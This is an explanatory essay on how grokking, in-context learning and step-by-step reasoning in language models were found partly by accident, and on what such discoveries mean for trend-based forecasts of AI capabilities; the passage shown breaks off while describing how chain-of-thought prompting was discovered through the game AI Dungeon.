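# Accidental discoveries in deep learning and what they mean for capability forecasting

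## What counts as an accidental discovery, and what is a trend forecast?

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a researcher at OpenAI went on vacation and forgot to stop a small neural network that was training on arithmetic problems. Automatic tests then showed that the network had gone from memorising its training examples to solving new problems. The team named this effect grokking.

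Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds such networks. Several of its important findings came about in a similar way, or became known only after people had built or released the system that showed them. Companies, governments and safety researchers plan around forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and many of those forecasts extend trends in past results. If some of those results depended on luck, it is unclear how far the forecasts can be trusted.

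### How a network learns, and how people score it

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, the computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would have brought the two closer, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next example. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer, and training reduces it.

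For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a fragment of a word). If the model gave the actual next word a probability *p*, the loss on that word is −ln *p*. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Researchers usually quote the average loss over a long text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so an average loss of 1.39 means a perplexity of about 4, and the model does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words.

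In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as a useful assistant. Writing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of this later training.

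Developers also keep some data out of training to use as a test set. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. A network with perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy has memorised the training examples. Usually the loss on both sets falls at first, then the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. This is called overfitting. Engineers normally stop training at that point, so researchers saw what happens later only because someone forgot to stop a run.

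Loss and accuracy need not move together. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 30 per cent while a wrong answer stays at 40 per cent, its loss on that question drops from 4.6 to 1.2, but its accuracy does not change.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, so that people can compare models. It can only measure what its makers thought to include.

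### Accident and sagacity

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word serendipity in a letter of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. He had read a fairy tale about three princes who made discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". One prince works out that a mule blind in the right eye has gone down the road ahead of him, because something has eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse. He came across the chewed grass by chance and inferred the rest. Walpole specified that finding a thing you are looking for does not count as serendipity, a condition that later users of the word have mostly dropped.

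Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, break the process into an accidental observation, somebody marking it as worth attention, and somebody with the expertise and contacts to make the most of it. Their example is Jocelyn Bell, who saw an odd trace from a radio telescope several times before she followed it up and found pulsars. (Estimates of how often science works like this run from about 8 to 33 per cent in the studies they cite.)

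The fullest classification comes from *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016). Yaqub spent six months in the archive of the sociologist Robert Merton collecting cases, which he sorts into four types by whether the discoverer had a definite problem in mind and by what the discovery went on to solve. In the Walpolian type, people look for one thing and find another, as Pfizer did when it tested a drug for angina and got Viagra. In the Mertonian type, they find what they wanted by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove and gave him the answer. In the Bushian type, people have no particular problem in mind but find something that meets an existing need, as Fahlberg did when he noticed the taste of an artificial sweetener on his hands. In the Stephanian type, the discovery comes before the problem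 it solves. Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903, saw that a film inside held the fragments together, and only later read of car passengers injured by flying glass.

Yaqub distinguishes these types from four mechanisms, which describe how serendipity happens. It is theory-led when an event stands out because it contradicts what people expected from theory, observer-led when it depends on one person's habits or instruments, error-borne when it starts with a mistake, and network-emergent when people need contact with others to see what a result means. He thinks each mechanism is necessary to some degree and that none is likely to be enough alone. The grokking story fits this view fairly well. It started with a mistake, the forgotten run, but it also took automatic tests to reveal the result and the accepted view of overfitting to make it seem odd.

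One of his medical cases closely resembles it, because there too a sensible rule about when to stop hid the result. Barry Marshall's laboratory was trying to grow stomach bacteria and threw out its culture plates if nothing showed after 48 hours. The attempts failed for months, until the plates stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend.

### Three kinds of surprise

An accidental discovery is a finding its discoverers were not looking for, whether it came from a mistake, a side observation or play. This definition keeps Walpole's condition, so it excludes Goodyear, who was looking for what he found.

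People keep exploring a trained model for months or years after it is finished, so AI needs a further category, the late-noticed ability. This is something a finished model could already do before anyone knew it. Medicine has similar cases. Yaqub reports that doctors were already prescribing minoxidil for high blood pressure when it turned out to regrow hair.

An overshoot is progress of a kind that people sought and expected, but that came sooner or was larger than they forecast.

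Most cases can be sorted by asking what the researchers were looking for, who had predicted the result, and how long the system had existed before anyone noticed the result, though none of these questions is quite as simple as it sounds.

Judging what someone was looking for depends on how much of the history you consider. Yaqub observes that Goodyear's moment at the stove looks like untargeted tinkering on its own, and that only the ten years before it show he was trying to solve a problem. It is probably fairer to judge the whole project than a single afternoon. Plans written beforehand are the best evidence of a project's aims, though a funding proposal may describe what would win the money rather than what the researchers expected.

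Yaqub notes that the astronomers Baade and Zwicky had predicted pulsars three decades before Bell discovered them, and that the discovery was serendipitous only because the observers did not know this. A forecaster has less excuse for not knowing, since the prediction was in print. When we ask whether a discovery was predicted, we therefore have to count anyone's prediction, but only if it was written down in advance. Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, argues that people can call a discovery serendipitous only in hindsight, once it has proved valuable. By then, people's memories of what they expected have had time to change. Yaqub compares a scientist who reports an earlier hunch to a lottery winner who claims to have known all along.

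The delay runs from the end of training to the first time someone documents the ability. It matters little if it lasts only a few days, but a good deal if it includes several months of public use. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

An invented case shows how much hangs on the answers. A company trains a model to summarise doctors' notes, and eight months after release a nurse finds that it also flags dangerous combinations of drugs. Nobody had aimed at this, and nobody had expected it from a model of that year. It is a late-noticed ability. (The nurse was not looking for it either, but the delay takes priority, because the ability was there to be measured all along.)

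If only the delay were different, and an engineer proofreading summaries saw the first such warning during training, the event would be an accidental discovery, because nothing would have sat unnoticed in a finished model. If the engineer and the date stayed the same, but the company had wanted drug warnings from the start and thought they were still two years off, it would be an overshoot. If a published forecast had named the right year, there would have been no surprise to classify.

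### What a trend-based forecast extends

A trend-based forecast fits a line or curve to past results and extends it. Forecasts differ in the quantity they track, and what a forecast can miss depends on that quantity.

The best-behaved quantity is loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

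where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is a floor that no amount of either will get below, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. Computing power enters because the cost of training grows roughly as *N* times *D*. With *a* at 0.3, doubling the size of the model cuts the size term by about a fifth, and each further doubling takes a fifth of what is left. A developer can use such a formula to estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it.

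It is less clear whether we can predict what the model will be able to do at that loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes the research on predicting specific abilities as less conclusive than the research on loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the stronger claim that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability of models with lower loss.

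A scaling law also assumes a fixed training method, but loss plotted over time reflects what developers learn between models, so its trend can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trend lines to OpenAI's figures for models since 2022 on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the next year's fall by a factor of about seven.

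A forecaster who watches only loss can also make the opposite mistake and miss progress. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length.

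A capability index merges many benchmark scores into a single scale to make the measure less narrow. The usual method, which comes from the statistics of school examinations, assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, then adjusts these values until the gap between ability and difficulty reproduces the observed scores as closely as possible. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough benchmarks overlap across models.

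A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR produces the best-known series of time horizons by timing people on a large suite of tasks and then giving models the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives its newest results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

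These measures can disagree. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while the capability indices stayed on theirs. METR's researchers hypothesize that the gap arises because models differ in how much use they make of longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### What the line takes for granted

*To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online comment from 2021, argues bluntly against relying on trend lines. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. AlphaGo continued the trend in earlier programs' ratings, but only because somebody found a different method after the search method behind those programs had stalled. On this view, long-run progress is a stack of S-shaped curves, each of which flattens out, that look like a line from a distance.

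This is a good argument against treating the line as an explanation, but it does not show that the line predicts badly. According to the comment itself, AlphaGo fell on the line.

Let *h* be the yearly progress that extra computing power yields with existing methods, *r* the number of useful finds in a year, and *g* the average gain from each. Progress over *T* years is then roughly (*h* + *r* × *g*) × *T*. The slope of a fitted trend line gives the sum *h* + *r* × *g*, but not the separate values of *h*, *r* and *g*. Extending the line is therefore safe only if future finds keep arriving at a similar rate and size, or if progress from computing power happens to make up the difference.

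Accidental discoveries make the rate of discovery hard to forecast. A forecaster can ask a company what its engineers plan to build next year, but not what they will find by accident. However, a change in a trend's slope doesn't prove that the rate of discovery has changed. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests that the trend in OpenAI's loss bent because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. gw offers this as the default hypothesis without insisting on it. If gw is right, the discoveries came at their usual pace but were applied unevenly.

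Abilities that are noticed late cause measurement errors, because the forecaster plots scores that are too low. If an index rises 12 points a year and every model is really 6 points better than its score, the slope is correct, but models reach each danger level half a year before the chart shows it. If the scores understate newer models by more, the slope is wrong too. In a passage reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the International AI Safety Report describes a related problem, the "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

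Overshoots can make a forecast's timing wrong. Going from a time horizon of one hour to 64 hours takes three years if the horizon doubles every six months, but two years if it doubles every four. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made this kind of correction in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. They had long expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers. The most bullish of them had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and now all of them thought it would likely arrive in 2027.

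Outsiders can find it hard to tell the classes apart. If a company keeps an accidental discovery secret, everyone else sees a model that arrived earlier than expected, and they can't tell from the curve whether it came from an accident or from planned work that went well.

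## How was grokking found, and does it matter outside small experiments?

The two published accounts of how grokking was discovered don't quite match. Quanta Magazine's story of the vacation comes from a talk that the team's leader, Alethea Power, gave in San Francisco in September 2022. Power told the audience, "And then one day, we got lucky. And by lucky, I mean forgetful."

MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* credits the discovery to Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards. They wanted to know how many example sums a language model needed before it could add any two numbers. At first, their models memorised the examples and failed on new ones. Then the pair accidentally left some experiments running for days rather than hours, and returned to find that the models had learned to add. They teamed up with colleagues to study the effect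 only after that.

In both accounts, the task was arithmetic and nobody meant the training to last so long. The accounts differ on whether one person or two left it running, whether automatic tests or the pair first detected the result, and whether a wider team was already at work. Both could be roughly true if Burda or Edwards was the one on vacation, but that isn't in either account.

The scientific paper, *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), includes none of this and presents the work as a planned study of how networks generalise on small artificial datasets. Leaving out the accident is normal practice, but anyone who counted accidental discoveries by reading papers would count this one as planned.

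Grokking counts as an accidental discovery, but only just. Burda and Edwards wanted a network that could add, and they got one, but nobody was looking for the delay between the network fitting its training data and generalizing to new examples.

### The published experiment

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1. Division works too if the number of hours is prime. On a seven-hour clock, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 is 10, which wraps round to 3. Power and colleagues mostly used a 97-hour clock.

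For each operation, the researchers wrote out the full table of equations, trained a network on a random part of it and tested the network on the rest. Every number had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 12 comes after 11. They compare the task to filling in the gaps of a Sudoku. The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights.

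The best-known run used division and half of the table, or 4,656 equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Test accuracy was barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only at about step 1,000,000. The test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps before falling. Anyone following the usual rule about overfitting would have stopped the run long before the loss began to fall.

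The team normally stopped training at 100,000 steps, but for this run, which was not the forgotten one, they raised the limit to a million to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also trained this network without weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and that choice matters for the explanation of grokking.

The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. The team measured this on a different table, which gives the result of carrying out any two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects in sequence. When the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Five such cuts would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time to memorise the training examples hardly changed. With much larger training sets,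 training and test accuracy rose roughly together. For a few operations, the network never generalised, even with 95 per cent of the table.

The colleague who forgot to stop the run was therefore also lucky in the amount of data used. There would have been no delay to notice with more data, and with somewhat less, the vacation might have ended before the network generalized.

Weight decay had the largest effect of the techniques the team tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others.

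### Why the improvement comes late

The most thoroughly tested explanation comes from Google DeepMind, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). It starts from the fact that a network can get its training examples right either by storing each answer separately or by computing the answers from a rule. The paper calls the parts of the network that do these jobs circuits.

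A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Even at perfect training accuracy the loss is not quite zero, and training can still lower it by widening the gap between the right answer's logit and the others. That generally takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way, by adding a penalty for size:

total loss = prediction loss + *α* × ½‖*θ*‖²

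Here ‖*θ*‖ is the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with small weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that storing answers takes one unit of weight per example, while the rule takes 500 units regardless of the number of examples. With 300 examples, storing the answers takes less weight, so once the network has memorised them, switching to the rule would not lower the total loss. With 5,000 examples, the rule takes a tenth of the weight that storing the answers does, but the network still memorises first because the rule takes longer to learn. Later, as a circuit for the rule begins to form, each training step can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule a little and shrinking the stored answers a little. Test accuracy stays poor while the stored answers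 dominate the output, then climbs.

The explanation implies a critical amount of data (500 examples in the made-up case). From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a dataset below the critical size. Nobody had reported this effect, which they named ungrokking. In their experiments, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, and the dataset size at which it collapsed did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had also predicted. Near the critical size, a few networks (at least 6 of 200) ended up with middling accuracy. A theory that predicts new effects deserves more credit than one fitted to existing results, as many in this field are.

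The most famous grokking run had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their account incomplete, and guess that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a model simple enough to solve with equations. In this model, one weak input determines the answer and many stronger inputs are noise. The model quickly fits the training data using the noise and learns the weak signal slowly, so test accuracy lags even without weight decay. Too much weight decay stops it from reaching the target accuracy at all. Weight decay is probably one common cause of the transition, not a requirement for it.

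Training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them towards the smaller weights of the solution that generalises. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses this shrinkage to derive how long a network takes to generalise after it has memorised its training data.

Whether a network groks also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small transformers took to learn modular division and, separately, to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. The smallest networks able to learn the task memorised so slowly that they found the rule first, with no delay. Larger networks memorised faster, and consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. From results for moduli up to 139, Song and Ye extrapolated that no size of network would grok consistently above a modulus of about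 168. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked in all ten runs.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out the rule it had learned. The network treated each number as a rotation.

The method is easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is a turn of 30 degrees. Adding 7 and 8 means turning 210 degrees and then another 240. The total is 450 degrees, one full circle plus 90, which lands on 3 o'clock. To pick the answer, the network in effect turns back *c* hours from that total for each candidate *c* and takes the cosine of the remaining angle. For 3, the remaining angle is zero and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value. The cosine is 0.87 for 4 and −1 for 9, which is on the opposite side of the clock from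 3.

The wrong answer 4 scores 0.87, close to the right answer's 1, so the network adds up the results from several clocks that turn at different speeds. If a second clock moves 150 degrees per hour, the right answer scores 1 on it as well, for a total of 2. The answer 4 scores −0.87 on the second clock, which brings its total to zero. No wrong answer gets a total above 1. The real network used five speeds. When the researchers removed those five from its output, performance collapsed, and when they removed everything else, performance improved slightly.

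Knowing the rule let them measure how much of it was present at each point in training. The restricted loss measures how well the network does using only the five speeds. The excluded loss measures how well it does on its training examples with those speeds removed, which shows how much it relies on memory. They counted time in epochs, or complete passes through the training data.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat even though the network was changing. The excluded loss rose steadily because the network was coming to depend on rotation, and the restricted loss began to fall. The sudden drop in test loss was the last stage of this gradual change, and came only after epoch 9,400, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. That removal was complete by about epoch 14,000.

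That result is attractive to anyone who hopes to predict new abilities, but the researchers could compute the measures only once they knew which five speeds the finished network would use. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at MIT later trained many networks on modular arithmetic and could recognise this method or a close relative in only about 40 per cent of the algorithms they found.

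### Does it happen in models people use?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, think grokking mostly doesn't matter outside small experiments. They class it as an edge case, a surprise that challenges intuition but doesn't appear prominently in practice, and they say it is not a practical concern in training frontier models. Researchers usually find it in small algorithmic datasets, and it fades as the data grows. People have produced it with other kinds of data, but only by starting the network with much larger weights than usual, and when the paper was written, attempts to observe the standard form in realistic settings had failed. Grokking also looks more dramatic when researchers plot accuracy instead of loss, and critics make the same complaint about emergent abilities.

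They object to treating grokking as a puzzle that needs its own solution. They consider it useful as an extreme case for testing general theories of how networks learn, and one of their examples is the search for better internal measures of progress.

Large language models probably behave differently. Varma and colleagues point out that modular arithmetic can be solved by an inefficient method that is learned quickly or an efficient one that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. Modelling language takes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, using circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. This would probably produce many small transitions at different times, which would look smooth when added together. Models are also typically trained on most of their pretraining text only about once, so they don't go through a long period of training on examples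 they have already learned.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for those small transitions in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They took ten evenly spaced snapshots from the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights that sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss fell to a low level and stayed there. To measure generalisation, they gave each snapshot light extra training in following instructions and scored it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

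The researchers found no single moment at which the whole model grokked. They then grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently right, and matched groups with similar content. Within the matched groups, test performance rose sharply some time after the training loss had settled, and the delay was longer for material memorised later. They call this local grokking.

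The study's design makes this result hard to interpret. If researchers group questions by when a model starts answering them correctly, accuracy in each group will jump at about that time whatever the cause. "Memorised" is also a loose word here, since a model can predict a passage accurately before training on it, as the authors note. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that the light extra training makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern, and that the study had no held-out set to compare with the training loss.

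Their own experiment is much smaller but better controlled. They trained language models of 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each pair, they identified the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical and checked whether that exact phrase appeared in the training text.

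The models reached 80 per cent accuracy sooner on phrases they had seen than on phrases they had not. In the 60-million-weight model, which the team trained three times, the lag ranged from 100 to 900 steps across five kinds of grammatical construction. A sixth eligible kind showed no lag. Random splits of the same sentences did not reproduce the effect, so it seems to depend on exposure. The training loss fell smoothly and did not show when the models learned each construction.

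It's unclear whether this should be called grokking. It isn't very surprising that a model at first does better on phrases it has seen, and a lag of at most 900 steps is far from the thousandfold delay reported in 2022. The paper's own term, "analogue", seems about right. The experiment also required constructions that the models learned after some delay but still within the window, so the result doesn't tell us how common such lags are.

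A different kind of delay may matter more in practice. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* describes work by Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun and colleagues at Rice University on image networks. Nobody had seen grokking in these networks on ordinary test pictures, but the team found a late improvement on adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to cause a network to make errors. They saw the same in a language model tested on altered text from Shakespeare. A developer who stops training when the usual score levels off could miss this kind of improvement, though it only makes a model more reliable at something it can already do.

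### Early warnings

If the change inside the network is gradual, it should be detectable without relying on the finished result, and two researchers reported signals of it in 2026.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures how much the order of training updates matters. Xu updates the network on one batch of examples and then another, then repeats the process from the same starting weights with the batches in reverse order. Both orders produce the same weights if the loss changes in a simple way around the starting point, so a gap between the two results shows that the loss surface is curved. The method gives a warning when this gap exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

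Xu tried this on translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on counting how many brackets are open in a string. In 11 of the 12 command-translation networks that grokked, the alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before grokking. On the bracket task, it went off 200 to 65,000 steps before. In the slowest runs, it went off within the first 5 per cent of the time to grokking.

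An alarm that early doesn't show when grokking will happen, which limits its usefulness. In two of the command-translation runs that differed only in random seed, it went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu also reports no false positives among six control runs, but that count reflects only that none of the controls grokked, not whether the alarm went off in them. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, curvature still grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked.

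*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses the network's internal representation of each example just before it gives an answer. Examples with the same answer form a cluster, and the early signal of grokking is the distance between clusters divided by the spread within them. In eight runs of modular multiplication, which grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, this ratio crossed its threshold an average of 950 steps before grokking. The lead was 400 steps for addition and 14,800 out of 20,200 for rearrangements of five objects, with one run each. The total size of the weights, a more obvious measure, crossed its threshold about 450 steps after grokking in the eight multiplication runs.

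This signal is limited as a forecasting tool because it needs held-out examples with known answers, so forecasters must already have thought of the ability and built a test for it. Xu's signal needs only training data, but it doesn't indicate what the network is about to learn. A third approach, from Irina Rish's team at the Université de Montréal, looks for early oscillations in the training loss. According to Communications of the ACM, these appeared in the arithmetic models that later grokked, and Rish suggests using their absence to decide which runs to abandon.

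All of this comes from very small systems. The networks in Xu's study had between 150,000 and 1.5 million weights, and Xu has not tested the signal on language models with billions of weights. Golwala's study used transformers with one to four layers, on tasks similar to those used in 2022.

None of these studies traces an ability of a frontier model to grokking. The discovery gave researchers a small case they could understand almost completely, and Jeffares and van der Schaar credit it with prompting some technical improvements, including a numerically steadier version of the function that turns logits into probabilities. But it has so far contributed almost nothing directly to the frontier capability trends that forecasters extend. It did change how much can be concluded from a flat test score, because in small networks trained on arithmetic, at least, the score alone can't show whether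 a model has stopped learning. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, asked MIT Technology Review whether we can ever be confident that a model has.

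## How did in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning come to light?

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It could pick up a new task from examples in the prompt and solve harder problems if it wrote out the steps first. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is named for the first ability and doesn't mention the second. Some of the first people to document step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 were playing a fantasy game.

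### Learning a task from the prompt

A good language model will continue the text "Peru: Lima. Kenya: Nairobi. Norway:" with "Oslo", and "Peru: sol. Kenya: shilling. Norway:" with "krone". Neither prompt mentions capitals or currencies, so the model picks up the task entirely from the examples, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Researchers call a prompt with several worked examples few-shot, and one with only a question or an instruction zero-shot.

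People had wanted networks that learn this way for decades. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a network on many small mathematical functions and then froze its weights. The network could still fit a new function from a stream of examples, because it stored what it learned in its internal state. They had designed the training to produce this ability, whereas in OpenAI's models it was a by-product of predicting web text.

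GPT-2 already showed a weak form of in-context learning. Radford, Wu and colleagues described the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (February 2019). To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after an article. To get a translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, then ended the prompt with a new English sentence and an equals sign. The results were mostly bad. With example questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-2 correctly answered about 4 per cent of a set of real search-engine questions. The French translations did surprise them, because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

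Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in the GPT-3 paper, tested whether the weak effect would grow with model size. They trained eight models, from 125 million weights to 175 billion, and gave each the same tasks with no examples, one example or a few dozen. Larger models did better in every condition, and the gains from size were greatest when the models were given examples. The largest model got about 30 per cent of the search questions right and added two-digit numbers without error. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got the sums right about half the time.

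OpenAI can fairly claim to have predicted GPT-3's in-context learning. Its GPT-3 paper argues that in-context learning should improve with scale because loss does, and presents the model as a test of that idea. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who had early access to the model, reports in *GPT 3* that the gains from scale continued as OpenAI had forecast, when many people had expected them to shrink. But the way the model picked up new tasks still struck Gwern as different in kind from GPT-2, and nobody had designed it to learn how to learn.

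A hypothesis that appears in the same paper as its confirmation isn't quite a prediction written down in advance. But GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier network, and a company doesn't usually pay for that unless it expects something. The rise from GPT-2 to GPT-3 counts as a fairly mild overshoot. Researchers had sought the ability for decades and had a poor version of it 15 months earlier, but people outside OpenAI hadn't expected so much of it to arrive at once.

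### Find the earlier case, copy what followed

The best-understood part of the mechanism is the induction head. A transformer has many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An induction head completes a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

Suppose a story introduces "Ms Varga", and "Ms" appears again some pages later. An attention head in an early layer has already labelled each word with the word before it, so "Varga" is labelled "comes after Ms". When the model reaches the second "Ms", a head in a later layer searches the earlier text for that label, finds "Varga", and raises its probability as the next word. This works even for names that never appeared in the training data, because it uses only the text in the prompt. It needs two heads in sequence, so an ordinary transformer with a single layer can't do it.

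Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, tracked these heads through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, since it has more text to go on by then. The difference was small early in training, then rose abruptly in a narrow window somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. It reached about 0.4 in units of loss, meaning the model gave the right token a probability about one and a half times as high late in a passage as near its start. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump.

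The team also tested whether the heads caused the improvement, since the timing alone doesn't prove it. When they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the jump came earlier and appeared even in one-layer models. Removing the heads from small models took away most of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

Here the jump shows up in the loss itself, whereas the late improvement in grokking mostly does not. It would still have been useless to a forecaster comparing finished models. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so if the timing was similar, the change was over within the first 2 per cent of the run, and every model anyone tested had already gone through it.

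Oddly, small and large models scored about the same after the jump, even though the GPT-3 paper had found that few-shot accuracy climbs steeply with size. Copying alone can't explain few-shot performance, since the prompt about Norway contains neither an earlier "Norway" nor the answer. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads match looser, more abstract patterns in the same way.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a rival explanation in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. Other researchers had found heads whose output encodes a task, such as "give the capital", as a list of numbers called a function vector. Adding that vector to a model's internal state on an unrelated prompt can make the model do the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt disabled the function-vector heads and the induction heads separately in 12 language models. Few-shot accuracy depended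 mainly on the function-vector heads, and more so in larger models. Many of those heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that learning to copy helps models develop the more general mechanism. That would fit both earlier findings, with every model learning a simple skill early and a more powerful one continuing to improve with size.

The ability isn't necessarily permanent either. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial task for much longer than usual. In-context learning appeared, then faded as a strategy that relied partly on knowledge stored in the weights replaced it. Nobody has reported a frontier model losing it this way.

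### Arithmetic in a text adventure

AI Dungeon is an online game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In July 2020 its creator, Nick Walton, announced a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3. Mind Matters (2020) reproduces the announcement, which mentions several weeks of work with OpenAI, comparison tests and extra training on the game's own data. So people had tested this model as a storyteller before its release.

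The GPT-3 paper reported that the model got only 29 per cent of two-digit multiplication problems right. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), early users of Dragon and OpenAI's programming interface found in July 2020 that they could get the answers by setting up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. This technique was later called chain of thought.

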